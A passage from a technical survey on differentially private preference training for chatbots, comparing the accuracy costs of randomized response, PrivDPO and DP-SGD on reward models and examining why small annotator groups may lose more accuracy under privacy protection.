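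Zhang, Shi and colleagues show that a system can sometimes provide privacy without adding noise to the reward model. Many chatbots choose their responses at random, giving higher probability to those with higher rewards. If the training data cover the possible responses well, one comparison changes the estimated rewards only a little, so it changes the probability of any response by a limited factor. This guarantee covers a single sampled response. Each further response adds to the total privacy budget, and the guarantee does not protect against someone who has the reward model's weights.

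A developer can lose the benefit of post-processing by using the comparisons again. This happens if the chatbot has had supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, or if the developer picks the best of several models by testing them on the private comparisons. FedBiscuit has the same problem, because its clients repeatedly report losses computed from their true labels. Those losses would need noise and a privacy budget of their own, even if every selector were private. Under a record-level guarantee, the developer also has to avoid reusing the prompts. Training the chatbot with PPO on users' own questions could expose those questions, even though the reward model's training protected them.

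## What a privacy budget costs in reward accuracy

In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, protecting each label at an epsilon of 1 lowered reward accuracy by about one percentage point on average, and an epsilon of 0.5 lowered it by three to four. Protecting whole comparisons lowered accuracy much further, to 55%, which is not far above guessing, even at an epsilon of 16, a very weak guarantee. Cho and Sun reached about 59% at epsilons between 0.5 and 2 by training only a reward model's scoring head, which limits what the model can learn.

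### How much a randomized label is worth

Randomized response makes preferences look closer to even than they are. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer response a, and each phone randomizes its owner's label at an epsilon of 1, which flips 27% of labels. The expected share of labels for a falls from 55% to 52.3%, so its lead over an even split shrinks from 5 points to 2.3, or 0.46 times its original size. For a given number of labels, the sampling error stays about the same, and it falls only with the square root of that number. To detect the smaller lead equally well, the developer needs 1/0.46², or about 4.7, times as many labels.

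When preferences are close to evenly split, a fraction tanh²(ε/2) of each label's information remains. This is equivalent to the factor in Wu, Thareja and colleagues' formula. The table applies it to the 161,000 comparisons in Anthropic-HH.

| Epsilon | Labels flipped | Information kept | Comparisons needed to match true labels | What 161,000 randomized labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.25% | 400 times as many | 400 true labels |
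| 0.5 | 38% | 6% | 17 times | 9,700 |
| 1 | 27% | 21% | 4.7 times | 34,000 |
| 2 | 12% | 58% | 1.7 times | 93,000 |
| 4 | 2% | 93% | 1.1 times | 150,000 |

When epsilon is small, the multiple is about 4/ε², so halving epsilon roughly quadruples the number of comparisons the developer needs.

The loss is larger when annotators mostly agree. At an epsilon of 1, the multiple rises from 4.7 for an even split to 5.9 when 75% of annotators prefer the same response, and to 11 when 90% do. This increase matters less for reward accuracy, because it takes few labels to identify the preferred response when the margin is wide.

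A cleverer way of randomizing labels on the phone wouldn't remove the penalty. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan prove that, for a linear reward model with d weights and n comparisons, any method with local label-level privacy has a squared error of at least the order of

d/n + d / ( (e^ε − 1)² n ).

The d/n part is the error without privacy. As the dataset grows, both parts shrink at the same rate, so a developer who collects ten times as many comparisons still loses the same share of the information in them to privacy.

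PrivDPO loses the same amount of reward accuracy, since its updates are identical to those of randomized response with the corrected loss. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan's central method, in which the server holds the true labels, should do better on large datasets, but they tested it only on synthetic data.

### When the server adds noise to gradients

Cho and Sun analyze record-level privacy for a linear scoring head trained with a form of DP-SGD. They bound how far the resulting chatbot falls short of the best one possible, measured by its true reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

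d/n + d / (n²ε²).

The d/n term is again the ordinary error from limited data, and d/(n²ε²) is the error added by privacy. Doubling the number of comparisons halves the ordinary error and cuts the privacy error to a quarter. Halving epsilon quadruples the privacy error and leaves the ordinary error unchanged. With enough data, the privacy error therefore becomes negligible relative to the ordinary error, which never happens with randomized labels.

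According to this formula, the privacy term is the larger of the two when n is below 1/ε², which is only four comparisons at an epsilon of 0.5. But the formula treats as constant a factor that depends on d. The proof divides the privacy term by the variation among the feature differences in the direction where they vary least. If no response's feature vector is longer than L, the average squared length of a feature difference is at most 4L². The variation is spread over d directions, so the least varied one has at most 4L²/d. Dividing by this multiplies the privacy term by a factor that grows at least as fast as d.

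With that factor included, the crossover is closer to d/ε² comparisons. For a head with 2,048 features, this is about 2,000 comparisons at ε = 1, 8,000 at ε = 0.5 and 205,000 at ε = 0.1. Real features are correlated, so they vary even less in some directions, and the crossover in the bound could be higher.

These numbers are only a rough guide to scaling and don't predict accuracy. For 2,048 features and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires at least 174,000 comparisons, but Cho and Sun trained their language model's head on 32,000. In their simulations with five features, the gaps between the results for different epsilons did narrow as the dataset grew, which fits the general pattern.

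### Measured accuracy

The table compares results on Anthropic-HH. The Qwen results come from Jiang and colleagues and the Gemma results from Cho and Sun.

| Model | What training changes | Protected unit | Epsilon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Whole model, DPO | None | No privacy | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Whole model, PrivDPO | One label | 1 | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Whole model, PrivDPO | One label | 0.5 | 59.4% |
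| Qwen2.5-3B | Whole model, DPO with DP-SGD | One comparison | 16 | 55% |
| Gemma-2B | Scoring head only, DP-SGD | One comparison | 2 | 59.7% |
| Gemma-2B | Scoring head only, DP-SGD | One comparison | 1 | 59.4% |
| Gemma-2B | Scoring head only, DP-SGD | One comparison | 0.5 | 58.9% |
| Gemma-2B | LoRA adapter, DPO with DP-SGD | One comparison | 2 | 52.0% |
| Gemma-2B | LoRA adapter, DPO with DP-SGD | One comparison | 0.5 | 51.9% |

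Equal epsilons in different rows don't mean equal protection, because the protected units differ. The accuracy figures also measure different things. The Gemma head is a separate reward model that scores each response directly. For the Qwen models, a response's score is how much more likely it is under the trained model than under the frozen starting model. For the Gemma adapters, Cho and Sun checked only which response was more likely under the trained model, without subtracting the starting model's probability. If training barely changed the adapter, the roughly 52% accuracy mostly reflects which responses were already more likely before training. This measure may therefore understate what private DPO learned.

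Jiang and colleagues ran most experiments with a single random seed. In preliminary runs with more seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The 1.2-point loss for Qwen at an epsilon of 1 could therefore be chance, but the 5.4-point loss at 0.5 almost certainly isn't. They also tested Pythia-2.8B and Llama3.2-3B, and used two more datasets. PrivDPO was less accurate than ordinary DPO for every model and dataset at both budgets, so privacy does appear to have a small cost at an epsilon of 1. These are averages over the three models:

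| Dataset | Comparisons | No privacy | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 161,000 | 64.5% | 62.8% | 59.1% |
| TL;DR | 92,000 | 66.7% | 66.1% | 65.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 64,000 | 69.8% | 68.5% | 66.1% |

These losses are small for a method that discards 79% of the information in each label at an epsilon of 1 and 94% at 0.5. This is probably because accuracy improves slowly once a model has trained on a few thousand comparisons, so the lost information would have added little. Anthropic-HH has the most comparisons but lost the most accuracy, so dataset size alone doesn't predict the loss. The reason may be that preferences about open-ended conversations are harder to learn than preferences about summaries. These figures are averages over annotators, and accuracy can fall further for small groups.

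The amount of noise predicts accuracy well. Jiang and colleagues also adapted a 2018 method, Duchi's mechanism, which gives the correct gradient on average but adds more noise than PrivDPO at the same epsilon. At the start of training, the random factor in each gradient has a variance of about 4.4 under Duchi's mechanism at an epsilon of 1, and about 3.9 under PrivDPO at 0.5. These two versions differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 points in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On Anthropic-HH with Qwen, for example, they reached 59.5% and 59.4%, while PrivDPO at an epsilon of 1, with a variance of only 0.9, reached 63.6%.

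Randomized response without the bias correction did better than its bias might suggest, losing an average of 2.6 points of reward accuracy at an epsilon of 1 and 5.6 at 0.5. PrivDPO lost 1.2 and 3.6. Flipping labels at random pulls every preference toward an even split, but with enough data it doesn't change which response is favored. Reward accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it is largely unaffected. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses does shrink. For Qwen on Anthropic-HH at an epsilon of 0.5, the gap was 0.040 with uncorrected labels and 0.154 with PrivDPO.

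At the same epsilon, accuracy rose with model size up to 14 billion parameters. With an epsilon of 0.5, PrivDPO reached 59.4% on Qwen models with 3 billion parameters, 63.2% with 7 billion, 65.6% with 14 billion and 65.2% with 32 billion. The 14-billion model trained with privacy was slightly more accurate than the 3-billion model trained without it. The paper has no results without privacy for the three larger models, so it isn't clear whether they lost less accuracy or were more accurate to begin with.

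### Why a small head does better under DP-SGD

The length of DP-SGD's noise vector grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters. Cho and Sun trained 2,049 parameters in the head and 102,400 in the adapters. If the noise in each entry has a standard deviation equal to the clipping threshold, the noise vector's length is about 45 times the threshold in the head and 320 times in the adapters. The sum of a batch of 64 clipped gradients is at most 64 times the threshold, and usually much less because the gradients point in different directions. So the summed gradient can be longer than the noise vector in the head, but not in the adapters.

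The imbalance is far greater for a whole language model. For DP-SGD at an epsilon of 16, Jiang and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.37 times the clipping threshold to each entry of the gradient. Over roughly 3 billion parameters, the total length of the noise is about 20,000 times the threshold, while the combined gradient from their batch of 64 comparisons could again be at most 64 times the threshold. Some of the noise averages out over many steps. But AdamW divides each entry of the gradient by its recent typical size, which here comes almost entirely from noise, so the useful part of each step becomes very small. This would explain why the DPO loss fell only from 0.693 to 0.688, while ordinary DPO reached 0.62.

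A better setup might have achieved higher accuracy with the same privacy budget. Jiang and colleagues kept the learning rate and batch size of ordinary DPO and varied only the clipping threshold, and values from 0.1 to 100 made no clear difference. A larger batch would have helped, because each gradient sum would have included more comparisons with the same amount of noise. The 55% result shows that DP-SGD fails as a simple replacement for the usual optimizer, but it doesn't show that record-level privacy is impossible for a model of this size.

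The privacy accounting also favored the head. Cho and Sun drew each batch at random, and their software calculates a lower epsilon for random batches because an attacker who can't tell which comparisons were in a batch learns less from the training step. Jiang and colleagues divided the data into fixed batches and went through it once, and their calculation included no such reduction.

Because the head's gradients are bounded, a high enough threshold can also make clipping rare, and Cho and Sun chose such a threshold in their simulations. For Gemma, however, they used a threshold of 1 and don't mention rescaling the features. A language model's feature vectors are usually much longer than that, so clipping probably shortened most of the gradients. This would do less damage in a linear head than in a deeper network, because the gradient of one comparison lies along its feature difference v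 whatever the weights are. Clipping therefore changes how much each comparison counts but not the direction of its gradient.

In exchange, the head can use only distinctions already present in the frozen language model's features. If no combination of Gemma's features captures what annotators like, more data or a larger epsilon won't help. Cho and Sun think this limit explains why accuracy rose by only 0.8 points when epsilon increased from 0.5 to 2. Even that rise is uncertain, since the standard deviation across their three seeds was between 0.5 and 0.7 points.

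They don't report the accuracy of the same head trained without privacy, so their results can't show how much privacy reduced accuracy. The small effect of epsilon suggests that removing the remaining noise would not raise accuracy much either, though removing the clipping might. Comparing the head's accuracy with the 64.8% that Qwen reached under ordinary DPO wouldn't isolate the effect of privacy, because the base models differ and Qwen trained on five times as many comparisons.

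The design also leaves the chatbot unchanged. The private reward model only picks among the chatbot's candidate responses, so the answer can't be better than the best candidate. In one example, a user asked for an executive's phone number. With two or four candidates, the system returned a made-up number, and with eight or more it returned a refusal. Generating eight candidates takes about eight times as much computation as generating one.

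### Budgets for a whole person

The accuracy figures above are for protecting one label or one comparison, but many annotators contribute more. The median in PRISM is 19 comparisons per person. If a person with 19 comparisons has a total epsilon of 1 and the phone divides it equally among the labels, each label keeps 0.07% of its information, and all 19 together carry about 1/76 as much information as one true label. If the phone instead picks one comparison at random, uses the whole budget on its label and discards the rest, that label carries 0.21 times as much information as a true one, or about 16 times as much as the 19 labels combined. The developer would still need about five people to match the information in one true label.

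Zhang, Lei and colleagues derive how the error changes with the number of people and the number of comparisons from each. Doubling the comparisons per person increases the error bound for randomized response by about 41% when each label's share of the budget is small, but lowers the bound for their own method, AUP-RLHF, by about 29%. Doubling the number of people lowers the bound by 29% for randomized response and by half for AUP-RLHF. There may be room for improvement, because the privacy part of the AUP-RLHF bound is larger by a factor of d than the smallest error they prove unavoidable.

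Federated training is even harder without a trusted server. If 64 clients each add enough noise to protect themselves, their combined noise has eight times the magnitude of what one trusted server would add, while the useful signal stays the same. A language model should be harder to train privately than the search model in the RAIFLE experiments, which had only a few dozen features and still lost 28% of its ranking quality at an epsilon of 1.

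### What happens to the chatbot's answers

Reward accuracy matters mainly because developers use the scores to improve a chatbot, but a loss in accuracy doesn't always make the chatbot's answers correspondingly worse. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare answers from models trained with PrivDPO, at an epsilon of 0.5, with answers from models trained with ordinary DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 chose the private model, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

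| Dataset | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 40.2% | 48.7% | 42.7% |
| TL;DR | 48.8% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 49.1% | 49.3% | 49.6% |

On Anthropic-HH, the private Qwen model lost 5.4 points of reward accuracy but produced answers nearly as good as the non-private model's. On TL;DR it lost only 1.8 points, but its summaries won 43.2% of comparisons. The private models beat the same models before preference training in 61% to 86% of comparisons, so a developer who has to protect labels would still keep much of the benefit of collecting them.

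The same tests show that the bias correction matters more than accuracy suggests. For Qwen on Anthropic-HH, PrivDPO was only 0.8 points more accurate than uncorrected randomized response, but its answers won 69.6% of the time. Training on uncorrected labels produces small score differences, so it changes the model's writing much less.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* that record-level privacy barely lowers reward scores when training uses DP-AdamW, which combines AdamW with clipping and noise. An outside reward model scored an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to 300 prompts. With DPO and DP-AdamW, the average score was 1.49 at an epsilon of 1, 1.70 at 2 and 1.88 at 3, compared with 1.87 without privacy. DP-SGD scored 1.69 at an epsilon of 3.

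This is weak evidence that such privacy doesn't reduce performance. The score at an epsilon of 0, where the data should have no influence, was 1.60, higher than at an epsilon of 1. The paper gives no error bars, and some scores in its text differ from those in its table. It also says that a standard method of calculating epsilon doesn't directly apply to its way of drawing batches, but lists that method in its experimental setup. Most of the advantage over DP-SGD may be unrelated to privacy, since AdamW beat plain gradient descent by 0.23 points without privacy and by 0.20 at an epsilon of 3.

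Private training can also make a chatbot worse than it was at the start. Cho and Sun measured how often this happened in simulations with seven features and an epsilon of 1. With a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, a policy based on their private reward model was worse than the starting policy in 26 of 30 runs with 100 comparisons, but in only 2 of 30 with 1,000. Private DPO made the policy worse in all 30 runs at both sizes. With a weaker penalty and 100 comparisons, private DPO was safer, making the policy worse in 9 runs, compared with 24 for the private reward model.

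## Why small groups lose more accuracy

An average over annotators can hide a large loss for a few of them. Differential privacy limits how much each person can change a model, so a group with few members has little influence on it. In experiments on images, text and personal records, groups with little or unusual data often lost far more accuracy than the average. Nobody appears to have measured this for reward models, so the argument for expecting it there is based on how noise and clipping work.

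### The same noise against a weaker signal

DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise at every step, regardless of who supplied the comparisons. Suppose 2% of comparisons come from people who prefer formal answers, and everyone else is indifferent to formality. Only that 2% pushes the model toward formal answers, so the push is one-fiftieth as strong as it would be if everyone shared that preference.

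For example, in a batch of 1,000 comparisons, each comparison from a person who likes formality might move the summed gradient by 0.1 in the relevant direction. If all 1,000 came from such people, the total would be 100, but if only 20 did, it would be 2. If the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 5, the signal is 20 times the noise in the first case and 0.4 times in the second.

Longer training makes up for this slowly. The total push grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the total noise grows only with its square root. The group would therefore need 2,500 times as many steps to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio, and every step uses some of the privacy budget.

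*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument, but its signal shrinks only with the square root of the group's size, which would leave the 2% group with a seventh of the signal. A bound in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) also uses a square root. Both figures put the group at a disadvantage, but the fiftieth describes its push in one training step, while the square root describes how reliably a model can learn from a given number of examples.

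A small group is at a disadvantage only where its preferences differ from everyone else's. If its members dislike factual errors as much as everyone else does, the model also learns that preference from the other 98% of comparisons.

### Clipping weakens the people the model gets wrong

Clipping mostly shortens the gradients of annotators who disagree with the model, so a group with unusual tastes loses the most influence.

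Suppose 90% of annotators prefer response a to response b and 10% prefer b. Let s be the probability the model gives to a. The majority's gradients have length 1 − s and the minority's have length s, both multiplied by the length of v. Without clipping, the model settles where the two pushes balance:

0.9 × (1 − s) = 0.1 × s, so s = 0.9.

This matches the real split. Now set the clipping threshold at 0.2 times the length of v. The minority's gradients shrink to 0.2, while the majority's are already shorter than that. The balance becomes

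0.9 × (1 − s) = 0.1 × 0.2, so s ≈ 0.98.

Reward accuracy on this comparison doesn't change, because *a* scores higher than *b* in both cases. But *a*'s lead grows from 2.2 points to 3.8, so anyone who later adapts the model to the minority will have to change the scores more.

Some versions of DP-SGD adjust the threshold during training to follow the typical gradient length, which can make the problem worse. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a program that estimates an average without added noise. In the data, 60% of the points lie around 0 and 40% around 1, so the right answer is 0.4. As the estimate approaches the majority, the majority's gradients shrink, and the threshold shrinks with them. Eventually clipping cuts every minority gradient to the same tiny length, so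 each point has equal influence on the estimate however far away it is, and the larger group pulls the estimate to 0.

The proposed remedy is to set a minimum for the clipping threshold. On two image datasets, this raised accuracy on the worst-predicted class by more than 10 percentage points over the version without a minimum, and by 5 points over a fixed threshold. The classes in one of those datasets are equal in size, but its shirts, coats and pullovers look alike. Clipping can therefore harm any group that the model fits badly, even a large one. The method uses only a small part of the privacy budget, to count how many gradients exceed a cutoff, but it gives the developer one more setting to tune.

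### Training a separate model for the group

A developer could train a separate reward model on the group's comparisons so that they don't compete with the majority's, but that model would have much less data. In Cho and Sun's error bound for record-level privacy, a group one tenth the size has ten times the ordinary statistical error and a hundred times the error from privacy.

The table applies this to a scoring head with 2,048 features at an epsilon of 1. With these values, the two errors are equal at roughly 2,000 comparisons. Errors in the table are scaled so that the ordinary error with 100,000 comparisons is 1.

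| Comparisons | Ordinary error | Error from privacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 300 |

These are bounds, so the real errors could be much smaller, but they show why privacy protection that adds almost no error for a large group can account for most of the error for a small one.

Randomized response removes the same share of information from every group, but the loss hurts accuracy more when the group is small. At an epsilon of 0.5, 50,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 3,000 true labels, which is still enough to train a fairly good reward model. A group with 500 comparisons is left with the equivalent of about 30 true labels.

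Suppose the developer only wants to know which of two styles the group prefers, and 60% of its members prefer the first. With 500 true labels, the majority almost always favors the first style. With 500 randomized labels, the majority favors the second about 14% of the time. With 5,000 randomized labels, that error rate falls to about 1 in 4,000.

### What experiments on groups have found

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) popularized the idea that differential privacy reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. In one experiment, they trained a model to read handwritten digits but kept only 500 images of the digit 8, under 1% of the data. With ordinary training, the model reached 97% accuracy on 8s and 99% on 2s. With DP-SGD at an epsilon of 6.23, it reached 77% on 8s and 98% on 2s.

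A random batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the model depended heavily on those few gradients. Clipping without noise gave 93% accuracy on 8s, which suggests that clipping alone explains a small part of the accuracy loss and that most of it appears once noise is added too.

The study found similar gaps in more realistic tasks. A model that classified faces by gender, trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned ones. A model that judged the sentiment of tweets lost more on African-American English, which made up 1,000 of its 61,000 examples. Group size didn't fully explain the gaps, though. In a dataset of wildlife photos, reptiles were relatively rare, but the private model still recognized them well.

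Their federated experiment, which trained a next-word prediction model on posts from 80,000 Reddit users, is closer to preference training. The private model did worse than the ordinary one for people who used 500 to 1,000 different words. It did better for people with extremely small vocabularies because it tended to predict very common words. A private reward model might similarly tend to predict the most common preferences.

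Later results for language models are less consistent. In *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the language model BERT to detect toxic comments in two datasets. They used AUC to measure how well the model separated toxic from harmless comments that mention a particular group. The table shows how much the AUC fell between ordinary training and training with an epsilon of 0.5.

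| Group mentioned | Jigsaw: training comments | Jigsaw: AUC lost | UCBerkeley: training comments | UCBerkeley: AUC lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 6,562 | 0.097 | 3,157 | 0.081 |
| Women | 7,589 | 0.079 | 7,157 | 0.067 |
| Transgender people | 445 | 0.008 | 1,126 | 0.033 |
| White people | 5,119 | 0.063 | 2,337 | 0.057 |
| Black people | 3,270 | 0.081 | 3,671 | 0.036 |
| Asian people | 640 | 0.016 | 1,038 | 0.069 |

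In the Jigsaw data, the two smallest groups lost the least. Before privacy protection was applied, comments about transgender people had an AUC about 0.10 lower than comments about men, so they had less to lose, but comments about Asian people started with a higher AUC than those about white or Black people. The estimate for transgender people is rough because the test set included only 129 comments about them. The groups are the people a comment mentions, not the people who wrote or labeled it.

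The apparent effect of privacy on fairness also depends on the measure used. By one common measure, stricter privacy made the toxicity models fairer, but mainly because they missed more toxic comments about every group. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) reports that privacy reduced stereotypes as measured by sentence probabilities, but not consistently in generated text or answers to questions.

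Suleymanov and colleagues found the most extreme losses in an audit of models trained on tables of personal records, which grouped people by a protected trait and by their true outcome. In a bank marketing dataset, a private random forest's accuracy for people with the favorable outcome fell by 55 points for those under 25 and by 43 points for older people, leaving both groups below 5%. For people with the unfavorable outcome, accuracy rose by 14 points for those under 25 and by 3 points for older people.

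This pattern suggests that the private model predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone. The people it misclassified had the rarer outcome, whatever their age. In another dataset, accuracy for some groups was below 5% even without privacy protection, so privacy does not explain every such low figure.

### The missing evidence on annotators

None of these experiments trains a model on preferences. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to report a reward model's accuracy under differential privacy separately for different groups of annotators.

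*Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) comes closest. It trains models on the preferences of groups in two opinion surveys and finds that methods that protect only labels work better than one that protects whole records. Its evaluation focuses on the overall balance between privacy and accuracy, not on which groups lose the most accuracy.

The claim that small groups of annotators lose more accuracy is an inference. The arithmetic of noise and clipping applies to any model trained with DP-SGD, including a reward model, but the size of the gap measured on digits or bank records doesn't carry over. A reward model usually starts from a language model that already represents many differences between responses, and annotators often agree, so the reward model may learn most of what it needs to predict a small group's preferences from everyone else's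 data.

A reward model also can't fail by falling back on a common label, as the bank model does, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, but a model that has learned the majority's taste can do far worse for people with the opposite taste. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues without added noise, a shared model's accuracy was 98% for one large group and near 10% for a small one.

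Reward models already fit some groups better than others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares reward models with survey answers and finds that demographic groups rank in a similar order across models, from best fit to worst. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments, groups with lower accuracy before privacy protection was added tended to lose more. If reward models behave the same way, the same groups would lose more accuracy across many models.

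PRISM includes annotators' profiles, so researchers could test this by training a reward model on it with and without privacy protection and comparing how much accuracy each group loses. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for image generators. The loss would be hard to measure for small groups, though. A group with 2% of PRISM's 58,000 comparisons has about 1,160, and holding out a fifth of those for testing would give its measured accuracy a standard error of about three percentage points.

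### What the remedies cost

In personal fine-tuning, the phone downloads a shared reward model, trains it further on its owner's comparisons, and keeps the result. Nothing leaves the phone, so the extra training needs no noise and uses no privacy budget.

Kim and colleagues tested this without differential privacy. They simulated two groups of 15 clients and two of 5, and used the 34 real annotators of Reddit summaries. The table shows average accuracy before and after fine-tuning on each client's data.

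| Starting model | Simulated: before | Simulated: after 10 steps | Real: before | Real: after 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared training | 50.3% | 51.3% | 51.2% | 54.6% |
| One shared model | 55.6% | 90.6% | 60.8% | 63.0% |
| FedBiscuit's clusters | 78.5% | 77.9% | 59.1% | 57.1% |
| One shared model, equal sampling of groups | 55.0% | 92.4% | 60.6% | 64.4% |

The shared model was a good starting point because it had already learned from everyone's data what distinguishes two responses. This part of the signal doesn't shrink with group size, so noise should degrade it less than it degrades the signal from the group's own preferences.

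However, this took 400 rounds of training the shared model. After 200 rounds, ten steps of fine-tuning left its accuracy at about 62%. The shared model fit the majority's preferences so closely that the ten steps corrected only 2% of its mistakes. More rounds solved the problem, but under differential privacy each round uses more of the privacy budget. Fine-tuning also needs data. The simulated clients each had about 1,200 training comparisons, while the median annotator in PRISM has 19.

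Sampling the groups equally fixed the imbalance within 200 rounds, but it makes members of small groups take part more often. In this setup, a client in a group of 5 would join about 22% of rounds, compared with 12.5% if the server picked clients at random. With the same noise per round, that client's epsilon would be nearly twice as large, which means a weaker privacy guarantee.

Clustering gives like-minded clients their own model, but that model has less data, so the privacy error grows quickly. Adding noise to the losses that clients report would also use more of the privacy budget and put some clients in the wrong cluster. On the real annotators, FedBiscuit did worse than one shared model even without noise. It had a clear advantage in the simulation before fine-tuning, though, so clustering may still suit phones that can't train a model themselves.

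*PAFO* (2026) combines the two approaches by training a reward model on everyone's data and then fine-tuning a copy on the minority's. If a server did this with differential privacy, it would use the minority's comparisons in both stages and everyone else's in only one. The minority would have to accept a larger total epsilon or more noise in each stage.

A server could also give a small group's comparisons more weight. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that DP-SGD's guarantee doesn't cover such weights. If the server multiplies a gradient by ten before clipping, clipping can undo most of the increase. If it multiplies after clipping, one comparison can move the total ten times as far as the noise allows for. The server then has to either add ten times as much noise for everyone or give the group much weaker protection.

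In APPA, the server weights whole groups by how poorly the chatbot has matched their preferences so far. If two groups have average past rewards of 0.8 and 0.9, the first gets 73% of the weight. Srewa and colleagues report that this improved the result for the worst-served group by up to 28% over plain averaging. Results for APPA's forerunner were mixed, and in one of their ranking tests the worst-served group scored 0.45 with adaptive weights and 0.47 with a plain average. Neither system adds noise. In a group the size of a country, a little noise would hide any one person's effect on the group's reward, but in a group of five, the noise needed to do this could make the weights nearly random.

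Collecting data from new people addresses the shortage directly. At an epsilon of 0.5, a group would need about 8,300 randomized labels to match 500 true ones. Asking the same people more questions doesn't help much if each person has a fixed total privacy budget. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) finds that models trained to predict individual annotators did better for those who agreed with others, but not significantly better for those who had supplied more annotations. The study is correlational and doesn't involve privacy, but it suggests that more labels per person won't make up for unusual opinions.

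Finally, a developer could let members of small groups choose a larger epsilon. Under randomized response, 500 labels carry about as much information as 30 true ones at an epsilon of 0.5, 107 at 1 and 290 at 2. But with an epsilon of 2 instead of 0.5, an attacker who starts at even odds could become 88% sure of a label instead of 62%. The choice of epsilon may also reveal who belongs to a group, because the server needs each phone's flip rate to correct the loss. If only one group uses an epsilon of 2, the server can identify its members from that number. Offering everyone the same choice would make it less revealing.

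### Rare judgments may need the most protection

People with unusual preferences often have more to lose from a leak. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models memorized some kinds of unusual judgment much more than ordinary ones. Suleymanov and colleagues argue that one record's effect on a model is roughly inversely proportional to the size of its group. In their tests, membership attacks were more successful against small groups.

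Weak privacy protection can lower accuracy for a small group and still leave its members more exposed to attack than other people. In criminal justice records at an epsilon of 5, one small group lost 28 to 45 points of accuracy, depending on which fairness method the researchers used, if any. The membership attack still worked better on this group than on the others, where it was close to guessing.

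For very small groups, every method that limits what an attacker can learn also limits what the model can learn. Suppose five comparisons are the only evidence of some taste. Reversing all five labels can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^(5ε). If a method is equally reliable whichever preference the labels show, its odds of learning the right one can't exceed that factor. At an epsilon of 0.1 per comparison, it can be right at most 62% of the time. At 0.5, the maximum is 92%, although a majority vote on randomized labels would be right only 72% of the time.

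The ceiling rises quickly with the number of comparisons and hardly matters for a group with hundreds. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues note that such limits are too weak to explain the gaps researchers have measured. Much of the loss in those experiments may therefore come from the training methods, which developers can improve without weakening privacy.
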